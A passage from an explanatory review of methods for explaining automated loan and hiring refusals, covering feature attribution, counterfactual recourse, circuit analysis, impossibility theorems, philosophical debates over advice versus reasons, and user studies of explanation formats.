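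The loan formula's score is also unusually easy to divide among its inputs, because each input adds or subtracts points regardless of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the *linearity assumption*, and note that researchers have criticised it with good reason. Suppose instead that the lender subtracts the 4 points only from people who are near retirement and owe more than €15,000. The refused applicant still scores 2 and the typical applicant 9. But the refused applicant's age and debt now trigger the penalty together, so there is no obvious way to split it between them.

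The popular method SHAP handles this by changing the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging the effects. If her debt changes first, it lowers her score by 1 point, and retirement then lowers it by 4. If retirement changes first, it has no effect, and debt then lowers the score by 5. The averages are −3 for debt and −2 for retirement, with income still at −2. These add up to −7, but they don't predict how her score would change if one input were different. Her score would rise by 4 points without the retirement input and by 5 with typical debt.

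Attribution methods have further problems when applied to neural networks. Barez and colleagues report that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Researchers have found that some methods are insensitive to the network's parameters, and that others react to input changes that don't affect the network. Barez and colleagues still consider attributions useful for debugging and for a first look at a model, which seems fair, but not for explaining its internal computation.

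One way to test an attribution is to erase the inputs it ranks highest and see whether the decision changes. With the original loan formula, the lender can erase an input by replacing it with the typical applicant's value. If the lender replaces retirement, the applicant scores 6 and gets the loan. Replacing only income gives 4 and replacing only debt gives 3, so she is still refused. This supports the claim that retirement was the main reason for the refusal.

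The complementary test keeps only the highest-ranked input and replaces the others with typical values. An applicant near retirement with a typical income and debt scores exactly 5 and gets the loan. Being near retirement was necessary for this refusal, in the sense that removing it reverses the decision, but it was not sufficient. Both test results depend on the replacement values. For instance, setting her income to zero would create an applicant unlike anyone the lender has seen, and a complex model's response would be weak evidence about this refusal.

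### Counterfactuals that match what a model has learned

Erasure tests show how a model responds to altered inputs, and counterfactual searches can use those responses differently. Altmeyer and colleagues ask whether a counterfactual resembles what the model itself has learned to associate with the desired outcome.

In one example, three methods each altered an image of a handwritten nine until a digit-recognition network classified it as a seven with high confidence. Wachter and colleagues' method produced an image that people could hardly tell from the original. The Schut method's image resembled those researchers use to fool classifiers. REVISE produced a much more convincing seven than the other two.

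REVISE looks best because it uses a second model, trained on real images, to keep its results realistic. But because that model has learned what sevens look like, the image would be convincing even if the network being explained had learned very little about sevens. Similarly, a lender's network might approve sensible borrowers but also anyone with thirty credit cards. A method like REVISE would suggest a higher income and lower debt, which would make the network look sound.

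Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it resembles real cases with the desired outcome. "Realistic" is a better word for this, since an explanation can be plausible to people for other reasons. They call a counterfactual faithful if it resembles what the network has learned about that outcome. To find out what the network has learned, they start from random inputs and repeatedly nudge them towards a higher score for the outcome, adding a little noise each time. This produces a collection of typical approved cases as the network represents them. The distance from the counterfactual to that collection measures unfaithfulness:

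unfaithfulness(x′) = average distance from x′ to the generated cases

Replacing the generated cases with real ones gives the corresponding measure of how unrealistic x′ is. The paper's method, ECCCo, searches for an input that gets the desired outcome while keeping three penalties low. They are for distance from the original input, a low raw score for the desired outcome, and the network's uncertainty about the new input. The raw-score penalty keeps the result close to what the network has learned.

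The table shows some of their results, with lower numbers being better. An ordinary network learns only to classify. The networks in the last three rows also learned to generate realistic inputs.

| Data and type of network | Method | Unfaithfulness | Distance from real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, ordinary | Wachter and colleagues | 4.10 | 0.95 |
| Credit, ordinary | REVISE | 4.09 | 0.63 |
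| Credit, ordinary | ECCCo | 3.84 | 2.13 |
| Housing, ordinary | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Housing, ordinary | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Housing, ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Housing, also generates inputs | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Housing, also generates inputs | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Housing, also generates inputs | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The danger is clearest in the housing results. REVISE's counterfactuals are almost equally realistic for both types of network, at 0.58 and 0.59, so they don't reveal that the ordinary networks have learned the data poorly. The distance between ECCCo's counterfactuals and real cases, however, falls from 1.94 to 0.69 when the network is better. The doctoral thesis *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI* (Altmeyer, 2026) concludes from this that a narrow focus on plausible explanations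 can lead people to trust untrustworthy systems.

On the credit data, ECCCo improves the faithfulness measure by only about 6%. It also has some built-in advantage, because its search favours inputs with a high score for the desired outcome, and the same score helps generate the cases used to grade the result. The grading method needs access to a network's gradients, so it can't grade counterfactuals for decision trees, which are common in credit scoring.

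Faithful counterfactuals have another drawback for refused applicants, because Altmeyer and colleagues found that they generally require larger changes than Wachter and colleagues' method does. An ECCCo counterfactual that describes a strange profile, far from the applicant's own, is poor advice for the applicant, though it may be a useful warning to the lender's developers.

A lender could try to fix the network instead of the explanation. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and van Deursen (2026) generate counterfactuals while a network is still learning and use them to bring what it learns closer to realistic profiles that people could reach. They report that the resulting networks give better counterfactuals and are harder to fool with small changes to the input. If this works for credit models, their faithful counterfactuals should become more realistic.

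None of this involves a model's internal computation. ECCCo uses only the scores that a network gives to inputs, so it would treat two networks with identical scores alike, even if they calculated those scores differently.

### Changing a network's internal parts

Someone who can change values inside the direct and estimating programs as they run can tell them apart. If they replace the refused applicant's estimate of remaining salary with the typical applicant's, which is 10 years, while the estimating program scores her, her score rises from 2 to 6. The direct program contains no such estimate to replace.

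Researchers do the same with neural networks, under the name *activation patching*. An activation is a number that some part of the network produces while processing an input. They run the network on one input, replace the activations of some part S with those from another input, and let the rest of the calculation continue:

effect of S = result of the normal run − result of the run with S replaced

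For the salary estimate, the effect is 2 − 6 = −4. The parts of a network aren't labelled with names such as "years of salary left", so researchers have to search for the ones that matter. A *circuit* is a set of parts and connections that together produce some behaviour.

Tests of circuits resemble the erasure tests for inputs. A circuit is necessary if disabling it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it can reproduce the behaviour alone. In the sufficiency test described in *MechRL* (2026), researchers run the network on an input that produces the behaviour, but replace all activations outside the circuit with those from an input that doesn't. If the predictions barely change, they call the circuit faithful.

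*From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, reports that the number of papers on explainability rose from 2 in 2025 to 11 in 2026, driven by methods that examine models' internals.

Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to account for. A circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, partly because networks often have several routes to the same output. Disabling one may change little even if the network normally uses it.

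A high score can also depend heavily on the examples used to find the circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits on tasks other than the ones they came from, with a score of 1 meaning that the circuit matches the full model. In one comparison, a small circuit found with arithmetic problems scored 0.92 on arithmetic but only 0.04 on identifying who receives something in a sentence. Some circuits scored below zero on other tasks, and a few scored above 1, so these scores are not percentages of behaviour explained. A lender might therefore learn little about how the network handles one group of applicants from a circuit found with another group.

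Careful researchers can also settle on the wrong account of a network. Barez and colleagues describe networks that learned to carry out operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. A 2023 study proposed an explanation of the method the networks had learned. A 2024 study argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a 2025 study found both incomplete and offered a broader account that covered them. The networks were small and the problems well defined, so explanations of larger networks deserve at least as much caution. Altmeyer's thesis likewise warns researchers against inflating findings in this field.

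### How much tracing explains

A more ambitious approach tries to trace all the main steps from a language model's input to its output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a partial copy of a model in which some of the calculations pass through *features*, units that often correspond to something people can name, such as "Denmark". They then diagrammed which features influenced which others in producing a particular output word.

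For a small language model with 18 layers, the largest copy predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so agreement on all text may differ. The explanatory diagrams accounted for 80% of the influences on the important steps when partial explanations counted, but scored 61% on a stricter measure that rewards complete ones. These diagrams were too large to read, and cutting one from 236 elements to 55 reduced its score on the first measure from 87% to 70%.

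To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add corrections that make the copy's output match the original's exactly. As with the two loan programs, matching outputs don't guarantee that the copy works the same way. They therefore changed features in the copy, made the corresponding changes in the original, and compared the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The diagrams' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. The diagrams are therefore a good source of hypotheses about a model, but each hypothesis still needs its own test.

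Some diagrams omit the most important step in the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The diagram showed that the model answered B because certain features marked B as the correct option, but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The method takes the attention weights as given, and in this case the model identified the correct option in computing those weights. A diagram of a model choosing between "approve" and "refuse" could likewise fail to show how the model reached its decision.

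The method also takes a lot of computing power. Barez and colleagues estimate that building such a copy for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and they consider it infeasible for the largest models for now.

Because these methods cover only part of a network, Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much of it they examined. A lender that traced its network and found no sign of age could report that it found none in the parts it examined, but not that the network ignores age. It could get a firmer answer with less work by changing R, the retirement input, for every past applicant and counting how many decisions change. That would show whether the network uses R for those people, but not whether it infers their age from other inputs.

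## Why one explanation often cannot both advise and give the reason

For many models, no short list that gives every input a number can serve both as the reasons a lender refused an applicant and as advice for the next application. This is true even if the lender can find valid advice and can test whether an explanation is faithful. The obstacle is partly mathematical and partly a disagreement about what lenders owe the people they refuse.

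### Advice that has to jump

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, treat the numbers as an arrow. A positive number means that the person should raise that input, and a negative one that she should lower it. The arrow from an applicant's profile to the nearest approved one is an example, so their result covers counterfactuals as well as feature attributions. They want the arrow to have two properties:

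- It is *recourse sensitive* if it points towards a change that would satisfy the person whenever such a change is within her reach.
- It is *robust* if it changes continuously, so that two people with almost the same inputs get almost the same arrow.

To state the first property exactly, let δ be the furthest that a person with inputs x can move. Let T(x) be the set of profiles that she can reach within that distance and that would satisfy her. Whenever T(x) contains at least one profile, the arrow φ(x) must have the form

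φ(x) = α × (y − x), for some α > 0 and some y in T(x)

This requirement is weak because the arrow can have any length and point to any satisfactory profile, and if she has no recourse, it can be anything.

Even so, the two properties can conflict when there is only one input. Suppose a model's only input is the amount of money a person asks to borrow. It has learned that people repay small loans and large ones secured on a house, but often default on loans in between. It approves requests of up to €10,000 and requests of €30,000 or more. Let x be the requested amount minus €20,000, in units of €10,000. The model then approves when x is at most −1 or at least 1. Applicants can adjust their requests by up to €10,000, so δ = 1.

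1. Someone with x between −1 and 0 can reach −1 but not 1. Her arrow must point left, so φ(x) is negative.
2. Someone with x between 0 and 1 can reach 1 but not −1, so φ(x) is positive.
3. Someone at 0 can reach both. Her arrow can point either way, but φ(0) cannot be zero, because the model refuses her if she changes nothing.
4. If φ is continuous, the negative values on the left mean that φ(0) cannot be positive, and the positive values on the right mean that it cannot be negative. It must be zero, which contradicts step 3.

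The advice therefore has to change abruptly at €20,000, because a person who asked for €19,999 needs to ask for less and a person who asked for €20,001 needs to ask for more. The conflict disappears if applicants can adjust their requests by at most €9,000. People who asked for between €19,000 and €21,000 then have no recourse, so the arrow can shrink to zero in that range and reverse direction.

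In their general theorem, Fokkema and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, there is a continuous model for which no method is both recourse sensitive and robust. How satisfied a person is must depend only on the model's outputs before and after she changes her profile. There must be some change of output that would satisfy her when the current output does not. The space of possible profiles must also contain a line longer than δ along which she is free to move. The theorem applies whether she faces no further limits, can change only a few inputs, or can move only in certain directions.

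The theorem does not apply to the loan formula from earlier. For people of a given age, the formula's approved profiles form a *convex* set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays in the set. Each refused applicant therefore has a single nearest approved profile, which shifts smoothly as her inputs change. For the applicant near retirement, the nearest approved profile by straight-line distance has €12,000 more income and €6,000 less debt. If she owed slightly more, both changes would be slightly larger.

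Fokkema and colleagues expect trouble with most models more complicated than this, including decision trees and neural networks, though they don't measure how often it arises. Cheon and colleagues found a real case of split approval in a model trained on public credit records. The model would have approved one person, who was using 99% of their available credit, at any level below 50.4% or between 65.1% and 67.7%, but not at levels between those two ranges.

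A lender could accept the jumps, since they happen at exceptional points such as €20,000 exactly. But everyone near such a point has close neighbours who get very different advice, and Fokkema and colleagues note that in extreme cases this could be true of every applicant. The lender could also describe the inputs differently, since "move further from €20,000" is the same advice for everyone in the example. They also suggest giving each person a set of options. If applicants could adjust their requests by €12,000, the lender would tell those between €18,000 and €22,000 that they could ask for either less or more. Near neighbours would then always have at least one option in common. This seems the most useful of their suggestions, and it fits with earlier proposals to send people several diverse counterfactuals.

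If a lender has to choose between recourse and robustness, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness. That seems right, because a sudden change in the advice can accurately reflect a model that people can satisfy in two separate ways. The theorem shows that recourse can conflict with robustness, but by itself it doesn't show that advice conflicts with faithfulness.

### Reasons that give no direction

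The conflict with faithfulness shows up when people use attributions as advice. Fokkema and colleagues describe a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. The score is the square of the difference. When the two are equally bright, several popular attribution methods give every pixel a zero. This is accurate in one sense, since a tiny change to any pixel has almost no effect on the score. But the zeros don't show the user that making the background much darker could get the picture accepted.

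In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a broader result about methods, such as SHAP, that have two common properties. A method is *complete* if its numbers add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the comparison score, as the −7 did for the loan formula. It is *linear* if, in a model that adds up separate terms, each input gets the number it would get if its term were the whole model.

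A more complete explanation can be less useful as advice. Suppose two models score people only on how many years they have been in their jobs, and both give a new employee a score of 0.

- The steady model adds 1 point for every year.
- The peaked model adds 2 points a year for three years and then takes off 2 points a year.

After four years, both models give a score of 4. Because there is only one input, a complete method has to assign it all 4 points in both cases. But a fifth year in the job would raise the score to 5 in the steady model and lower it to 2 in the peaked one. The attribution correctly measures how much her four years have added compared with a new employee, but it contains no information about what a fifth year would do.

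Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with any reasonably flexible class of models, including ordinary neural networks. Someone who has only the attribution cannot be sure of doing better than a random guess about whether raising an input will raise the output. This result is for the worst case, but they also report failures on average across eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. For example, a lender can find out what effect another year in a job would have by changing that input and running the model again.

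According to Cheon and colleagues, lenders in the United States commonly use SHAP or LIME to pick the inputs that contributed most to a refusal and list them in the letter. Cheon and colleagues tested lists of up to four inputs on the FICO credit records, using a simple linear model. In 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists, the person could not have been approved by changing any one of the listed inputs alone.

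These figures make the methods look somewhat worse than they are, because no single change would have worked for 59% of the refused people. Among the other 41%, the SHAP lists included a helpful input a little more than half the time, and the LIME lists less than a fifth of the time. Leaving out inputs that nobody can change raised the share of all lists with a helpful input from 22.7% to 29.7% for SHAP and from 7.3% to 23.2% for LIME, but most lists still had none.

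Cheon and colleagues propose ranking inputs by *responsiveness*, the share of permitted changes to an input that would lead to approval. For one person refused by a more complex model, SHAP listed four inputs, including age and credit utilization, but changing any one of them alone would not have led to approval. The responsiveness list included monthly income and having several credit lines, and changing either could have reversed the decision. But someone given only the responsiveness list would not learn that age was among the largest contributors to the refusal.

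Reasons can also change when a lender retrains the same kind of model on the same data with a different random seed. If two inputs are closely correlated, as income and the ratio of debt to income usually are, the old model may rely more on one and the new model on the other. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining, and put every input in a definite order. In the worst case, either order is equally likely. They recommend averaging over 25 or more models and reporting ties, which gives a steadier answer but describes the whole group of models rather than the one that refused the applicant.

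### Faithful to the model or to the world

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, think lenders should stop looking for one explanation for both purposes. People who audit a model or want to contest a decision need explanations that are as faithful to the model as possible, while people who want a better result next time need advice that is faithful to the real-world process the model is meant to predict.

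König and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Careful drivers tend to buy minivans, so the insurer's model predicts a lower risk for people who own one. An auditor has to know that the model uses minivan ownership. But a driver who buys a minivan to get a lower premium won't drive any differently, so her real risk will stay the same. The researchers would therefore leave the minivan out of the advice, because they want recommendations to improve the real outcome as well as the prediction. So the audit and the advice can conflict over an input the driver could easily change, not only over fixed traits such as age.

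The two kinds of explanation also give different figures for the loan applicant. According to the causal calculation, she needs €12,000 more income, because some of the extra money would pay off debt. With her debt held fixed, the formula requires €15,000 more. The lower figure reflects how her finances would change, while the higher one is faithful to the model. An applicant given either figure without being told what it measures could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

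König and colleagues suggest that a lender give everyone advice and offer an audit explanation on request. This would work for people who already suspect a problem. But an applicant who has been told only about her income has no particular reason to ask about age, so the people who most need the audit explanation may be the least likely to request it.

They also say that the two kinds of explanation converge if a model can predict accurately from causes alone. This holds for the minivan, which would drop out of such a model. It is less convincing for age, because retirement lowers many people's incomes and a model built only on causes of repayment might still include it. The audit explanation would then have to mention retirement, but the advice could not. The two explanations would share an account of how the inputs affect repayment, but an applicant's options are only part of that account.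 The proposal also assumes that the lender knows the full causal model and that the inputs predict the outcome perfectly. König and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are strong.

### Planning a life

A lender that sends only one kind of explanation has to decide whether advice or the reason matters more. *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) gives the fullest defence of recourse. People make long plans in which each step depends on the one before. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a well-paid job, and the job to look after her family. A refusal upsets the whole plan, and she can make a new one only if she knows what it would take to get a different answer.

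They draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit's argument that some goods are valuable because they deliver a benefit across many possible situations. A friend, for example, would still be on your side if things went badly. They argue that recourse is also such a good, because a person who has it can expect to put things right after a bad decision, whatever that decision turns out to be, and so can plan without constant worry. They also offer a Kantian argument that human dignity rests on the capacity to set goals and direct one's own life, and that recourse protects that capacity.

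The argument gives a good reason to value recourse, but a sentence of advice about income is not enough, because it deals with only one refusal. To be secure in the way Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe, a person needs to know that she would have a way forward after other refusals too, and that the lender would honour its advice. Their definition of recourse is also broader than the usual one in computer science, because it includes appealing against a decision based on faulty data. They would have lenders tell people which profile would succeed, and let them either appeal if they already fit it or make the changes by a given date.

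Neither of these routes serves the applicant near retirement. Her data are correct, so she has no error to report, and the profile that would succeed has a higher income but does not mention the age penalty. She needs to know about the penalty to plan sensibly. If she learns that this lender will take 4 points off every application she makes from now on, she may try a different lender instead of spending two years pursuing a higher salary. Planning depends on knowing which options are closed as well as which are open, so this defence of recourse also supports giving reasons.

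### Understanding first

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, go further and conclude that explanations should aim at understanding before anything else. In their example, which closely resembles the applicant near retirement, a bank refuses a 65-year-old mainly because of age. The counterfactual that gives recourse, $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income, leaves out age, the most important reason.

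They argue that such advice moves responsibility from the bank to the applicant, and they compare it to a fire in a block of flats. The fire spread quickly because the developer had used flammable materials, against the safety rules. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls and had installed several fountains there instead. The tenants could act on this in their next flat, but it would be an absurd answer to why the fire spread.

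The comparison works partly because readers already know that the developer broke the rules. If the building had been up to standard, advice to keep flammable things away from the walls might have been sensible. A faithful explanation can also place responsibility on the applicant, as when someone with enormous debts learns that the debts led to the refusal. So whether a letter shifts responsibility unfairly depends on what caused the refusal and whether the lender left that cause out.

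Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also say that recourse explanations assume the model is fair and reliable. That claim is too strong for advice in general. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano mention a Black job-seeker who changes the name on a CV to get past a biased screening program. A friend could suggest this, and the job-seeker could do it, while both think the program is indefensible. But they can think so only because they know about the bias. The objection is hard to answer when a lender sends only advice, because the applicant then has no chance to judge the model.

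Venkatasubramanian and Alfano anticipated the complaint that recourse burdens individuals, and reply that wealthy and well-connected people already have recourse, for instance through lawyers who get parking tickets cancelled. They want to spread it more fairly. They also see the risk of self-blame, and propose a limit on how demanding advice can be. Above that limit, the lender would describe the easiest route but warn that it is probably not worth pursuing. This deals well with impossible demands, but does little for an applicant who faces a manageable demand made for a bad reason.

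The understanding-first view has its own difficulty in identifying the main reasons. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh distinguish core reasons from peripheral ones but admit they have no method for finding the core ones. They mention a few possibilities, two of which give awkward results for the loan formula.

- *Closeness to the decision boundary.* If a change in R counts as one unit of distance, the retirement counterfactual is closer than the one about €15,000, which is 1.5 units away. If a change in R counts as two units, income becomes the core reason. Nothing in the model settles the scale.
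- *Inputs that matter across many applicants.* If one applicant in twenty is near retirement, the penalty takes off only 0.2 points on average. Income would look far more important, and the explanation would miss the very reason that the view is supposed to reveal.

They also expect understanding-first explanations to uncover bias that works through proxies. A faithful explanation would name the proxy, such as a long credit history, but an applicant might not realise that it stands in for age.

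These problems make the proposal harder to carry out, but they don't excuse a lender from explaining its decisions. With the loan formula, the lender can list all three contributions and the comparison it used, and let the applicant decide which contribution matters. With a larger model, the lender would have to choose which contributions to list, and it should explain how it chose.

### Whether recourse is an explanation at all

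Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, would settle part of the dispute by renaming recourse as recommendation. They argue that finding good advice is a problem like choosing which films to suggest, and that explaining a decision is a separate task. They point out that an applicant who learns she was too old gets an explanation without recourse, while one who learns about her debt but not the main reason gets recourse without a proper explanation.

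The age example shows only that some explanations are not advice, so all advice could still be a kind of explanation. The debt example is better, but it depends on how much an explanation has to include. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that, on a minimal view, any true answer to a what-if question provides a little understanding. "With €15,000 more income you would have been approved" meets that standard, because it is a true statement about how the output depends on one input.

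"Recommendation" is a much better name for causal advice. "Earn €12,000 more and you will be approved" is a forecast about the applicant's salary, her debts and the model together, and it could turn out wrong even if the lender understood its model perfectly. Calling it a recommendation makes clear to her what kind of statement it is and encourages lenders to ask what she is really able to do. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien suggest judging recommendations by the economist Amartya Sen's *capability approach*, a theory concerned with people's real opportunities and not only with what they are formally allowed to do.

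The two camps' positions are partly compatible. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that lenders may give advice as long as they always give the core reasons too, and nothing in the mathematics rules out a letter with two parts. The camps still disagree about people who have no recourse. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the usual list of reasons from these people and alerting developers or regulators, because a list that includes, say, credit utilization would encourage them to make changes that cannot help. Under the understanding-first view, they should get reasons like everyone else.

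The understanding-first answer seems better here. If the applicant near retirement cannot raise her income, the lender can tell her that her age took off 4 points and add that no change she can make would reverse the decision. She would not waste effort paying off her debt to get this loan, and she would know what to ask the next lender about.

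## Acting on a refusal and contesting it

Researchers have seldom checked whether people can use valid advice. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) cites a survey of more than 100 methods for generating counterfactuals, which found user tests for only 21% of them. The paper also reports three experiments testing whether counterfactuals are better than simpler explanations at helping people reapply.

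### Advising students who missed out on an internship

Participants played career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills. The participant could pick up to four courses, spread over three semesters, and each course added one star. The plan had to get the student accepted as early as possible, because the students were struggling to pay their rent. A successful plan earned the participant a bonus of up to 10 cents, and faster plans earned more. A weighted sum of skills, much like the loan formula, decided each application, but participants never saw it.

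In the first experiment, each participant worked with two kinds of explanation, neither of which took account of the course timetable. One was a counterfactual, a set of star ratings that would have got the student accepted. The other was a list of *reason codes*, here the three skills that counted most, in order of importance. The courses needed to reach the counterfactual's ratings took two semesters with a convenient timetable and three with an inconvenient one, even though a different combination of courses would then have got the student accepted in two.

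The later experiments compared reason codes with a feature attribution and then with a pair of counterfactuals. The second figure in each cell below is for reason codes.

| Explanation compared with reason codes | Students accepted | Semesters, convenient timetable | Semesters, inconvenient timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual (100 participants) | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 |
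| Feature attribution (100 participants) | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals (102 participants) | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 |

The semester figures are averages over successful plans, so the best possible result is 2 and the worst is 3. A single counterfactual did not significantly raise acceptance, and when the timetable was inconvenient it added nearly half a semester to students' plans. Most participants copied the courses in the counterfactual even when that route was slow. Participants given reason codes more often weighed skills against time, and many favoured the second skill on the list if courses in the first came too late.

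Showing two counterfactuals raised acceptance by about 16 percentage points, but participants again tended to copy one of them, even when both were slow. In a further condition, where one of the two fitted the timetable, students finished in 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 with reason codes. Sending several options, as Wachter and colleagues proposed, therefore seems to help if at least one of them suits the person.

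In every experiment, about three quarters of participants preferred the alternative explanation to reason codes, but all three alternatives slowed students down when the timetable was inconvenient. A lender that chose its letters by people's stated preferences could easily pick the less useful ones.

The experiments show that counterfactuals can mislead people, but not how often they do. Upadhyay and colleagues designed the inconvenient timetables so that the courses suggested by the counterfactual would be slow. They consider this closer to real life, since no lender's software has all the facts that matter to an applicant. That is true, but the missing facts don't necessarily make the suggested route a bad one. The task also suited reason codes unusually well, because students could improve every skill on the list and every improvement helped. For the loan applicant near retirement, the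 first reason code would be her age, which is important for her to know but wouldn't show her how to get the loan.

Lenders could learn some of the missing facts by asking. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 41 people choosing between recourse options cited feasibility and had their own limits for inputs such as income and credit score. If the career counsellors could have entered which semester was too late, the software could have left out the slow courses.

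### Ranges instead of single targets

A counterfactual can also give a range of values that would succeed. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 252 adults in the United States, who played people refused a loan. A model trained on public loan data made the decisions from the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. Half the participants saw single targets, such as an income of $854, and half saw ranges, such as $412 to $1,013. An application with every value inside its range was certain to succeed. The explanations came as a table of numbers, a written sentence or a set of number lines, and each participant saw only one format.

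Participants then answered 12 questions of three types. They had to pick the change most likely to win approval, predict the decision on a new application, and say which input of an approved application could change the least before the application lost its approval. People with ranges got 9.24 questions right on average, against 5.46 for people with single targets. They also rated their own understanding higher, at 18.33 out of 25 against 13.49. Presenting the explanations as number lines rather than sentences made no significant difference to understanding, though people with number lines finished about two minutes sooner.

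The participants' comments help explain the gap. Of the 125 people given single targets, 45 judged a new application by how close it came to the target, which is unreliable because a close application can still fail. People given ranges could check whether each value fell inside its range.

This is useful to someone preparing a new application, but it partly tests whether people can read the explanation. The ranges often contain the answer, so a person can look it up without knowing how the model works. An experiment in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this difference matters. In it, 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. Some saw no explanation, and the others saw feature importance scores, single counterfactuals or ranges. While the model's prediction and the explanation were on the screen, only the people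 with ranges estimated prices significantly better than those with no explanation. Once the prediction and explanation were removed, no group was significantly better at predicting the model's output.

For the loan applicant, a range might be "an income of at least €55,000 and a debt of at most €20,000". This gives her more room than a single target, but it leaves out some profiles that would succeed, such as an income of €50,000 with a debt of €10,000. It also doesn't mention her age.

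Some participants in VanNostrand and colleagues' study wanted reasons as well as targets. Of the 252 participants, 69 were puzzled about why the model required the values it did. For example, some of the advice was to borrow more, which people found illogical. A few suspected that the lender was predatory.

### What mock refusals leave out

None of these participants had lost anything. The career counsellors could enrol a student in a course with a click, whereas a real applicant has to complete it and may give up halfway. Real applicants also know their own circumstances and have much more at stake than 10 cents, so they may be quicker to abandon bad advice. So the experiments could overstate or understate the harm. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that their negative findings are more likely than their positive ones to hold for real applicants, because real life involves even more factors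 that the model leaves out. That argument supports their claim that counterfactuals can fail, but it doesn't support any estimate of how much time real applicants would lose.

A lender could find out by randomly varying its refusal letters and recording who reapplies, who succeeds and how much time and money they spent. This would also produce the before-and-after records that Plečko and colleagues recommend.

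The tasks also gave participants no way to object. A counsellor who thought the employer had misjudged a student could still only choose courses. So the experiments can't show whether advice discourages people from complaining, though there is some reason to suspect it. Budde and colleagues mention a study in which people who found the advice more reasonable were also more likely to accept the decision, though this is only a correlation. In the loan and house-price experiments, ranges made people trust the model more or rely on it more. If a sensible letter about income leads an applicant to accept a refusal that was based on her age, the letter has shifted responsibility onto her and kept her from complaining. These studies did not test whether this happens.

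### Three kinds of faulty decision

Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, which can include reviewing, correcting or rerunning it. They ask only for information good enough to start a review, rather than information good enough to overturn the decision. To start one, the person has to show a serious possibility of error. European law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, but they need evidence to use it. Huang and Grote consider three kinds of fault and ask whether a counterfactual would reveal each one.

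The first ground for contesting a refusal is discrimination. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, failed to get jobs with employers that used personality tests to screen applicants. His complaint depends on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview with a better test result. If that were false, he couldn't say that the test had kept him from getting the job. But he also has to show that his condition lowered his result and had little bearing on the work, and he had reports from earlier jobs to support this. Someone without such reports might have no case, even if the same counterfactual were true of them.

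A counterfactual about race can be enough by itself to contest a refusal. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The year of experience may be the smaller change, but they argue that Kenji is entitled to rely on either counterfactual, partly because nobody has a sound way to measure which change is smaller.

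Recourse software leaves out traits that people cannot change, such as race, so it would offer Kenji only the extra year. Leaving out these traits makes the advice practical but also removes most of the evidence of discrimination. Some inputs could still appear in both the advice and a complaint, such as Behm's personality test, which he could perhaps have retaken.

Giving people the main reason for a refusal, as Sullivan and Kasirzadeh recommend, wouldn't always reveal discrimination either. Suppose a man near retirement earns €60,000 and owes €60,000. His score is 12 − 6 − 4 = 2. Debt lowered his score more than age did, so a letter giving only the main reason would mention debt. Yet without the age penalty he would score 6 and get the loan. Huang and Grote think this kind of dependence is enough for a complaint, whatever the main reason was.

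Changing one trait at a time can also miss discrimination. Suppose an employer's program favours only white men. A rejected Black woman would still fail as a white woman or as a Black man, but would succeed as a white man. Finding such cases requires changing traits in combination. With k yes-or-no traits, there are 2^k − 1 altered versions of a person to check, since each trait can change or stay the same and one of the 2^k results is the person unchanged. That is 7 versions for three traits and 1,023 for ten.

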